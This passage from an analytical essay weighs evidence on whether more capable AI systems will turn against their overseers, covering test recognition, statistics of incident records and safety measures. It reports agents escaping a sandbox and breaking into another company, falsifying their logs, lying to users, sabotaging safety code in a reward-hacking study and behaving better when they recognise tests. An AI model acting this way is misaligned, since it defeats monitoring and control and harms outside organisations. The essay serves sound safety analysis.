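| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely | Training has had effects that developers did not foresee |
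| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely | The models may recognise the tests |

The four grounds are not fully independent, so combining them adds less strength than it would if they were. A model that concealed its aims until it was strong would make both the experience with earlier models and the alignment tests misleading, for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges some of this, listing among the limitations of its analysis that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

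The protection that comes from models' weakness also fades as they become more capable. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's August rating of the danger from misalignment was one step above the "very low" in its earlier risk report. It also notes that models have saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests of their ability to automate AI research, scoring so well that the tests can no longer measure further improvement. A company that relies on its models' limits for safety needs to measure those limits, and this is becoming harder.

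Sceptics draw a more reassuring conclusion from the record. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that standard techniques had cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude, which would contradict the claim that misalignment becomes intractable above some level of capability. People in Bostrom's story draw almost exactly the same lesson. A falling failure rate is good evidence that the techniques work on systems that developers can retrain, but no system has reached the level in dispute. El Louadi also wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in AI. Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were planning together around what they believed a scorer would check.

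### When a system recognises a test

Developers try to learn about a system's aims by giving it chances to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. This fails if the system can tell it is being watched. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could acquire a similar habit in training if graders saw its behaviour only in test-like situations.

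Language models already recognise many tests as tests. They sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and they may also notice this without writing it down. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that accompanies this recognition, some models behaved worse, which suggests that their good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test. METR (2026) warned in March that test recognition might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

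A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is not necessarily scheming. Most people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, usually without intending to deceive anyone. But the examiner still sees better driving than usual, and developers who want to predict a model's behaviour outside the test have the same problem.

Models also make the opposite mistake. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, they treated real organisations' systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A model that is too ready to believe it is being tested may therefore behave worse in the real world than one that never considers the possibility.

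This confusion could help overseers. A scheming system that cannot tell a real opportunity from a staged one risks exposure every time it acts, and developers can increase that risk by staging tempting opportunities. Those on Yudkowsky and Soares's side reply that the decisive opportunity is very hard to fake. Developers can easily leave a false password in a file, but to convince a highly capable system that it could overpower every government, they would have to control almost everything it could observe.

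### Where hidden aims would come from

If a system has a hidden aim, something in its training must have produced it. Critics of the treacherous turn point out that developers reward behaviour, and that a secret plan to seize power years later earns no reward. They add that language models are already fairly general and mostly do what people ask without any sign of biding their time. METR's catalogue gives the critics some support, since the agents in it overreached to finish their current task, often clumsily.

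The usual argument is that training cannot distinguish a system that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims from one that behaves well because doing so is to its advantage, since both receive the same reward. This explains why training might fail to remove a hidden aim, but not why the system would have that aim.

Anthropic's researchers tested one possible origin in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They started with a model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it further on invented documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with the code that signals success so that the tests seem to have passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because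 the tricks worked on them. They never trained or told the model to do anything malicious.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests for quite different kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained deceptive reasoning, in which it planned to hide bad aims behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

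MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to correct the model's behaviour. Standard safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation, made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked better. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Apparently the wider misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from cheating that appeared to be forbidden. Training a model to break one rule may make it more likely to break others.

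The experiment shows that an ordinary training fault can lead to hostile behaviour, but not how often it does. The researchers had taught the model the tricks in advance and chosen tasks where those tricks would work. The model might also have been imitating the many sinister machines in fiction when it talked of bad aims, and a few test scenarios cannot establish that it would have pursued those aims for long. The researchers did not consider the model dangerous, because normal safety tests easily exposed its hostile behaviour.

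In one respect, this result counts against a silent treacherous turn. The hostility appeared early, in a model too weak to benefit from it, and was visible in the model's reasoning. The attempted repair is more troubling, because a developer who had tested the retrained model only in conversation would have found nothing wrong and might have deployed it as an agent.

### If capability grows gradually

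Many alignment researchers, including some at AI companies, accept that nobody can fully rehearse the moment when a system could take control, but they doubt that this moment will come as a complete surprise. They expect developers to release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with more. If a tendency to act covertly is growing, some of these models should show it in increasingly large failures well before any of them could take over. These researchers also think an alignment method is unlikely to work one day and fail completely after a little more training.

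The incidents of 2026 support the gradual view to some extent. Anthropic had described both faults behind its models' break-ins in its published reports on earlier models. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages without permission in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. In each case, a smaller failure came before a larger one of the same kind, as the gradual view predicts. But the smaller failures did not prevent the larger ones, so developers can have plenty of warnings and still not act on them in time.

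A gradual increase in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a system values taking control at 100 points, continued cooperation at 10 and a failed attempt at zero. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 100*p* points on average, so the system will cooperate until *p* passes 10% and then stop, even if *p* has been rising by only one percentage point a month. This system would probably provide a warning, since an attempt made just above the threshold would fail about nine times in ten. If it valued cooperation at 90 points, it would wait until *p* passed 90%, and its first attempt would probably succeed.

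Whether there is a warning depends on how patient the system is. A system has little to gain by waiting if it expects its developers to replace it next year with one that has different aims, but if it expects its successors to share its aims, it can leave a takeover attempt to them. Critics think it far-fetched that a model would care only about a distant takeover, identify with models that do not exist yet, and never make a mistake that reveals this, when models still make mistakes at everything else. This objection is strong for present models but will weaken as models make fewer mistakes. The July agents also helped one another even when this somewhat hindered their own tasks, which makes cooperation among AI systems easier to imagine but is not evidence of loyalty to future ones.

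Defenders of the before-and-after argument have another answer that does not depend on patience. Suppose that 24 relevant things change between the systems people can safely study and the ones they cannot. People might discover 12 of these changes from early failures and another six through careful thought. Any one of the remaining six could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The numbers are only an illustration, and the last step is the weakest. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though many things are different there. Most unforeseen differences cause ordinary faults that people can repair, but surprises become far more dangerous if the system itself resists repair. So this answer, too, depends largely on whether the system's aims conflict with those of its overseers, and gradual growth in capability does not settle that.

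Gradual growth might also be fast. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into AI, but AI systems are starting to do the research. METR had much wider access to Anthropic's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If AI shortens the time between generations of models, developers will have less time to understand one generation's failures before training the next. Investigators needed weeks to explain the July attack alone. Cotra writes that it is already hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

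### The "normal technology" reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. They argue that risks arise mainly when organisations deploy a system, and that organisations can manage them at that stage. In their view, a system must prove reliable on less important decisions before a company gives it important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

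This approach deals well with systems that take instructions too literally, because they fail early and openly. It is less effective against a system that behaves well to gain more responsibility, since each success would bring that system closer to its goal. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, though an important one. Defenders can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for signs of deceit. They can also limit the damage with measures that work whatever the system's goals are, such as giving it only the access it needs, making its actions reversible and securing the computer networks it might attack.

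Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it may turn out to be zero and that research can help establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and better measurements could settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where no measurement now would remove the uncertainty. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, treats the risk from AI as more like that of nuclear war. Each comparison is partly right, because experiments can show whether a given kind of training produces hidden aims, but not how companies and governments will train and use systems that nobody has built yet.

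The 2026 reply also objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not the technology. Its main example is chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and for years argued that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013 the human had nothing left to contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor know this history, but they regard chess as unusual because speed matters so much in it, and they expect people who work with AI to keep up with it in most other fields. The reply answers that AI has surpassed human performance at predicting the shapes of proteins and has produced new results in proving theorems, and that neither task depends mainly on speed. If people no longer add anything to the teams that check AI systems, human control over AI will depend on the AI systems doing the checking.

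Some recorded failures do not fit the essay's account of deployment well. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Epic sepsis model to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex AI where safety is at stake. Yet many hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers discovered how poorly it worked, and it had not first passed any test that would have revealed the fault.

The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious difficulty, because the harm came from an internal test that lacked deployment safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings. OpenAI's agents were both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into another company to satisfy a scorer that did not exist.

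The same incident supports the essay's advice about defences. Hugging Face locked the agents out without knowing whose they were or what they were trying to do, and OpenAI's ordinary product safeguards would probably have made the attack much less likely. Neither measure required anyone to decide whether the agents had hidden aims. But Hugging Face locked the agents out only after they had broken in, so such measures need to work sooner against a more capable attacker.

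## How much a record of past incidents can predict

Both sides in the argument about more capable systems use the past as evidence. El Louadi found falling failure rates reassuring, while Cotra read the July attack as a warning. Long before anyone collected AI incidents, doctors and safety engineers worked out what conclusions a record of failures can support, and much of their answer is simple arithmetic.

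### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a disaster. The risk could still be well above zero. If it were 3% per operation, the chance of no disasters in 100 operations would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The surgeon's record would therefore be surprising if the risk were 3%, and more surprising if it were higher.

The rule of three generalises this. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule works well for more than 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about a complication rate of zero.

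For 9,000 trials, the upper limit is 0.033%, or one in 3,000. The true rate could be far lower. If it were above the limit, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents. If someone searched them all and found no system scheming against its overseers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/9,001, or about 0.033%. At best, this would limit scheming's share of reported incidents, and only if those incidents were a random sample and somebody would have recognised scheming when it occurred. It would not limit the risk of scheming across all uses of AI, because the collection does not count harmless uses.

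### Why incidents are not trials

A raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate these factors. They looked for conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms behind those entries rose much more, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few entries summarised many cases. Neither increase shows that chatbots became more dangerous, since far more people may have been turning to them for help. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to find out. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving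 no answer when the top of a quantity's plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

Drug regulators accept the rule of three for a side effect that never appeared in a clinical trial, because the company knows how many patients took the drug. But their guidance advises against calculating frequencies from unprompted reports received after a drug goes on sale, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. AI incident databases are much more like those reports than like a trial.

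The statistical rule also requires independent trials. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes 456 runs in which agents never broke a particular rule, but the runs were repeated attempts at only 114 tasks. Treating every run as independent gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the rate of violations, while counting tasks gives 2.6%. The same problem applies to incidents that did occur. The 700 or so agents in the July attack shared a message board and mostly ran on one model, so as evidence about AI systems in general they are closer to a single observation than to 700.

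Even perfect figures would describe only the systems that people have already used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a forecast about a new product can go wrong in two ways. The sample of old products may be unrepresentative by chance, or the new product may not belong with the old ones at all, and more data helps only with the first problem.

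They also calculate how well a record of successful products would predict the success of a new one if it did belong with them. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For ten generations of AI models without a serious attempt to escape control, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next generation will make such an attempt. Millions of harmless conversations with each generation would not change this figure, because each generation counts as one trial. The formula also assumes that the next generation resembles the earlier ones, which believers in a treacherous turn dispute.

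### What safety engineers require

Aviation rules require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini examined how far testing could support a claim that software meets this standard. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 and a 10% chance of completing another 9,000. For a 50% chance of completing another billion, it would already need that many failure-free hours, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years.

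An observer can claim more only by starting with a strong belief that has a scientific basis, such as the system's very simple design. Suppose a program runs for 1,000 hours of testing without failure. To give it even odds of running a million more, the tester must have more or less believed before testing that it would last that long. The program must also stay the same, and the tests must resemble real use.

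Other engineers later cited the paper as proof of a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit and that any limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but this shifted the doubt from the length of a test to whether it could be trusted. Strigini (2025) shows how much such doubt matters. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a mishap at one in ten million, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the real figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model recognised its safety tests faces much the same problem.

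Regulators can ask for less than a lifetime guarantee. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that when a new airliner enters service, regulators need confidence only that a small fleet will operate safely for the first six months. If it does, that experience supports confidence in another six months with more aircraft. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation each safe period can support, using self-driving vehicles as their example.

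Their assessor begins with a probability that the vehicle's design has no dangerous fault, say 90%. If there is a fault, nobody knows how often it causes a mishap, so the assessor assumes the rate that makes the prediction most pessimistic. A fault that often caused mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a fault that almost never caused them would probably not cause one in future either. The worst case is a fault between these, with roughly a 70% chance of having caused no mishap so far. Even then, the vehicle has a 94% chance of running without a mishap for five times as long as it already has. The table shows the starting confidence an assessor needs for a 95% chance of no mishap.

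| Future operation, compared with past | Starting confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

In the last row, the safe record adds almost nothing to what the assessor already believed. Fleet growth also uses up the allowance sooner. One safe year can support five more if the fleet stays the same size, but only about a year and a half if new vehicles join at a steady rate.

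The method requires that the vehicle and its use stay the same, or that any change is shown not to reduce safety. Past trips must also be a fair sample of future ones, and a single mishap destroys the confidence. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions suit a vehicle with a simple job in a mine or factory, but suit a consumer car on public roads only in its early days. AI developers are in a worse position than car makers because they keep replacing their models, customers keep finding new uses for them, and nobody has verified a design well enough to justify a starting confidence of 92%. Anyone who had used the method to build confidence that OpenAI's agents would not attack outsiders would have had to start again in July.

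Evidence can keep some value after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to somewhat easier conditions. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, confidence in its safety is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to 90%, and more of them would barely help. The gain depends on having good reason to think the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and whether that is true for more capable AI is disputed.

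A newer method estimates the chance of kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. It uses an old idea from statistics that if 1,000 test sessions produce 20 kinds of failure that each appear exactly once, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind is roughly 20 in 1,000, or 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit on that chance. A developer can check the limit after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. The tests must be independent and match real use, or differ from it in ways the developer can correct for. The limit covers how often new failures will appear, not how bad they will be, and a system waiting to make a treacherous turn could pass.

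### An illustrative calculation

None of these methods can turn the incident record into a probability that future systems will be hostile. The record can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, shows how strong that evidence is. The numbers in this example are invented.

Let H be the claim that more capable systems will work against their overseers, and start it at a probability of 50%. Suppose an event like the July attack had a 30% chance of happening by now if H is true and a 10% chance if H is false. Among 1,000 imaginary histories, the numbers would be as follows.

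| | Event happens | No such event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| H is false | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Seeing the event leaves only the 200 histories in the first column. H is true in 150 of them, so its probability rises to 75%. If no such event is seen, the other 800 histories remain, and H is true in 350 of those, so its probability falls to about 44%.

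Before anyone knows what will happen, there is a 20% chance that the probability will rise to 75% and an 80% chance that it will fall to 43.75%. The average is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 43.75% = 50%, as it must be, because the two columns divide up the 500 histories in which H is true. Nobody can therefore expect an observation to raise their confidence whichever way it turns out, and if an event would count for a view, its absence must count somewhat against that view.

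The two effects need not be equal. Here the event moves the probability by 25 points and its absence by only six, because a record without the event was likely either way.

Under this rule, people who treat the July attack as evidence of adversarial AI should have become slightly less worried for as long as nothing like it happened, and people who were reassured by the earlier lack of such attacks should have become more worried in July. A similar constraint applies to people who dismiss the attack because OpenAI left its agents unmonitored. If such attacks depend only on how carefully a company runs its agents, then a year without one at a careful company is no evidence that the agents are harmless.

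The rule also applies to a future absence of attacks. Cotra's commentary on the attack, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, has a subtitle warning that this "might be the last one we get". If no similar attack follows, that will support Cotra's fears only if this outcome was more likely under them than under the alternatives. Better isolation and monitoring after a scare would also prevent similar attacks.

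### When the record is nearly uninformative

The result depends heavily on the two chances in the middle of the next table, which again starts from 50%.

| Assumption | Chance of event if H is true | Chance if H is false | H after the event | H after no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| Careless companies cause such attacks either way | 30% | 25% | 55% | 48% |
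| Such attacks are very rare either way | 1% | 0.1% | 91% | Just under 50% |
| Hostile systems usually hide until they are strong | 5% | 10% | 33% | 51% |

If careless companies are the main cause, the record hardly matters. If attacks are very rare, one attack is strong evidence, but a record with no attacks is almost no evidence. For anyone who expects a patient, hidden adversary, as in the last row, an open and clumsy attack counts against H. They could fairly reply that H also covers impatient adversaries, but the attack would then support only that version of H.

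*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers. A test that finds none is good evidence about common harms but very poor evidence about rare ones. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a risky one, which gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, or a safer one, which does so for 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the probability that it is the risky one falls from 50% to 7%. Even if they produce exactly one, the probability falls to 13%, because the risky model should have produced about five. But if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, no harmful answers in 520 prompts leaves the probability at 49%, while exactly one raises it to 66%.

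Poor reporting weakens the evidence from silence but not the evidence from a public report. If half of all events like the July attack stayed secret whether or not H was true, a public report would still raise the probability of H from 50% to 75%, but silence would lower it only to 47%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly, in how many patients and for how long researchers looked for side effects when a drug study finds none. Readers could ask similar questions about a company's clean safety record.

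The opposite mistake is to give related incidents too much weight by treating them as independent. In the original example, the July event triples the odds on H. Someone who started at 50% and tripled the odds for each of Anthropic's four break-ins would reach 99% from those four alone. But all four happened in exercises built by the same partner, so they share part of their cause.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. The same tripling of the odds moves a sceptic from 5% to 14% and a pessimist from 90% to 96%, so both can reason correctly and still disagree. Anyone who starts at exactly 0% or 100% will never move. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises analysts to use all the information they have rather than a deliberately cautious figure. For AI, this would mean stating a starting probability and how likely the evidence would be under each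 hypothesis, ideally before the evidence arrives, because people who choose those likelihoods after an attack can easily make it look inevitable or irrelevant.

### Observations that would separate the views

An observation is useful here if it is much more likely under one view than the other. Kaur compares tests on this basis. If a test provokes harm 90% of the time when a model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is not, one clean result lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 10%. With ordinary prompts, if the dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and the safer one half as often, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the probability as much. A test that provokes harm 90% of the time from both kinds of model cannot distinguish them, despite its high success rate.

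By this standard, most of the incident record has little bearing on the dispute, because both views lead us to expect fraud with deepfakes, false medical alarms and agents that cheat to finish a task. Researchers would learn more from the pattern of a model's errors. A system pursuing a hidden goal should keep erring in the same direction, while an unreliable system's errors should vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and measured how much of their error was inconsistent between runs. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and Hägele and colleagues think that scale alone is unlikely to remove the inconsistency. They expect failures more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Consistent errors would not prove hostility, though, since even the Epic sepsis model gave the same wrong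 score every time it received the same data.

Another sign would be a growing gap between tests and real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a sample of real traffic to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The hazard view will gain support if such forecasts stay accurate as models become more capable and gain more access. If models increasingly behave worse in use than in simulation, the adversary view will gain support, provided that investigators rule out new kinds of use as the cause and find that the models had recognised the simulation.

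The most telling evidence would be behaviour that reduces a system's own reward. If an agent gave up a good score to keep a secret channel open, or to protect a later model from retraining, its behaviour would be hard to explain as an effort to finish a job. Some of the July agents did help others when doing so left them worse off, but their training in teamwork may explain it. OpenAI could test that explanation by training a similar model without rewards for cooperation. If that model still took risks for other agents, the adversary view would have much better support than the attack itself provides. If it didn't, the result would support the hazard view.

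## Which safety measures the cases call for

Developers have to choose safety measures before anyone settles whether later systems will work against their overseers. Some of the most useful measures work either way, which makes the choice easier.

### The cases side by side

The last column of the table is inference throughout. Other inferences carry a label.

| Case | Main causes | Did anyone intend harm? | Did the system act against its overseers? | Who detected the problem | Measure most likely to have prevented it |
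|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Software that discarded an object's history, a braking delay, a distracted operator | No | No | Nobody until the crash | Leaving Volvo's emergency braking on |
| Epic sepsis model | Training that relied on doctors' orders, little local testing | No | No | Nurses noticed the false alarms of 2020, and researchers measured the wider inaccuracy | Testing on each hospital's patients, with only the scores from before treatment |
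| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Reward signals that together favoured flattery | No, though eight US states say OpenAI engineered ChatGPT's agreeableness | No (inferred) | Testers had doubts, then users complained | A sycophancy test that could block the release |
| METR's 44 agent incidents | Hard tasks, and training that rewards finishing them (inferred) | No sign that any person did | Yes, to varying degrees | METR and the developers | Narrower permissions and routine monitoring |
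| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Impossible tasks, weak isolation, training that rewarded some rule-breaking | No person did | Yes | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week later | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring that covered the test |

The evidence for the last column is strongest for Uber, because Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on. It is weakest for GPT-4o, because OpenAI might have set the pass mark for a sycophancy test too low, given that the version it restored was also sycophantic.

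The table is a poor guide to defences against misuse because no person set out to do harm in any of these cases. Fraudsters and other malicious users account for the largest share of recorded incidents.

### Measures that assume no opponent

Someone looking for hazards might take some safety measures that someone looking for a hostile machine would have little reason to take. For example, a hospital tests a sepsis model on its own patients to check whether it suits the setting where staff will use it. A car company adds a signal when the software delays braking, so that an honest operator can act in time.

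The July attack also called for this kind of measure. Perhaps a third of the ExploitGym programs had no honest solution, so OpenAI could have removed those tasks or given its agents an accepted way to report that a task was impossible. In one of Anthropic's break-ins, the model had first tried to give up, but a fault in the set-up blocked the command. A way out helps only if the system is willing to take it, so this measure does not follow from the adversary model.

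In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2025) makes the general case for hazard-centric work. Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that about two thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk, while very few dealt with human extinction. Kasirzadeh argues that lawmakers can regulate observable failures without judging stories about superintelligence. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that present fixes will not work on much more capable systems by arguing that safety engineering has always advanced in steps. Early aircraft inspections, for example, grew over decades into today's strict rules.

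The cases support much of this. Uber's engineers, Epic and OpenAI each identified a fault, changed the system and measured an improvement. But an AI model, unlike an aircraft, can look for a way around a repair. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a separate OpenAI case, in which an internal model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It did so to post its results on the public site GitHub, although its instructions said to post them only to Slack. Earlier models had stopped trying when they met the same obstacle. Tests with those models would have made the sandbox look secure, because its security depended partly on how persistent the model was.

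Safety engineers can adapt their methods to systems like this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds: how developers built it, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in its own observation, understanding, decisions or actions. The July attack fits this scheme quite well. Training had rewarded some rule-breaking, some tasks were impossible, and the agents decided to go past limits they had correctly stated. To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of its tools. Investigators who assume the system is passive could still be misled by the logs, since some of the July agents had added false entries to theirs.

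### Measures that work either way

The Institute for Security and Technology compared the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic with one at the UK's AISI. In the institute's own cybersecurity tests, agents took 17 unsanctioned actions, and a Claude Mythos 5 agent took 15 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

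In all of these incidents, the testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A safety engineer and a security specialist would both want to change that combination. Testers can't easily keep the filters on, because these tests measure what a model can do without them, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. Live monitoring is probably the one protection that every tester could have added without spoiling the test.

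The two models recommend the same four measures here, but the adversary model demands a stronger version of each.

| Measure | Version that deals with hazards | What an adversary model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Remove access that the task does not need | Expect the system to look for other access, such as a stray password |
| Isolation | Check for connections left open by mistake | Have skilled testers try to get out |
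| Monitoring | Record actions and send alerts about unusual ones | Keep the records where the system cannot change them |
| Incident reporting | Collect accidents and near misses | Check each account against evidence the system did not produce |

The 2026 cases called for different measures. Anthropic's partner had left an internet connection open, and a routine check could have found it. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI could have found the flaw in advance only by having someone search for a way out, though a further barrier could have made it harmless.

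Most of OpenAI's remedies belong in this group. OpenAI organised its plans under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI isolated its next major model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it, and monitored complete records of the model's work, including its written reasoning.

### Measures that assume an opponent

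Only the adversary model gives developers a reason to distrust a system's reports as a matter of policy, and to doubt its good behaviour in tests. An ordinary engineer also checks reports, but expects any errors to be accidental. Under the adversary model, developers would verify a system's statement that it followed the rules, and would treat a clean test result as weak evidence if the system could tell it was being tested.

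Most of the evidence for these measures comes from METR's catalogue, in which some agents lied to their users or concealed what they had done. In the other four cases, distrusting the system would have changed little. The car and the sepsis model could not deceive anyone, GPT-4o flattered its testers openly, and proper isolation would probably have stopped the July attack whatever the agents reported. The argument for these measures therefore depends mainly on what later systems will be like.

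eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions in OpenAI's evaluations, and that OpenAI called it its most aligned model so far. But it was also harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Under the hazard model these are separate findings, but under the adversary model the difficulty of monitoring also makes the better score less reassuring, because OpenAI has less evidence about why the model behaved well.

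### What suspicion costs

These precautions take time and money even if the system is not an adversary. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August, and continued to delay some smaller experiments. The pause was still partly useful, because OpenAI used it to improve isolation and network controls that also protect against ordinary mistakes.

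Monitoring for rare misconduct also produces false alarms, for the same reason the sepsis model did. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million agent runs involve serious deception, and that a monitor catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs. It will raise about 10,100 alerts, of which only about one in 100 will be real. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may stop looking closely, like the nurses at Michigan or the operator in Uber's car.

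Restrictions can also obstruct defenders. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate the July attack with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but safety filters stopped the models from handling real attack code. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, reports that the staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Anthropic and OpenAI filters guard against malicious users rather than hostile AI systems, but any defence that cannot distinguish attackers from defenders will sometimes stop the defenders.

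Misdirected attention may do the most harm. A team looking for hidden aims in GPT-4o could have found none and approved a model that encouraged people's delusions. Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who repair today's systems, and may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations.

If a safety measure would reliably prevent a loss 1,000 times as large as its own cost, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above one in 1,000. Keeping logs out of an agent's reach costs little, so even a sceptic should accept it. Stopping training for months needs much more evidence. Comparing costs with expected losses stops being useful when the imagined loss is human extinction, because a large enough loss can justify almost any expense, however weak the evidence that it will happen.

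### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

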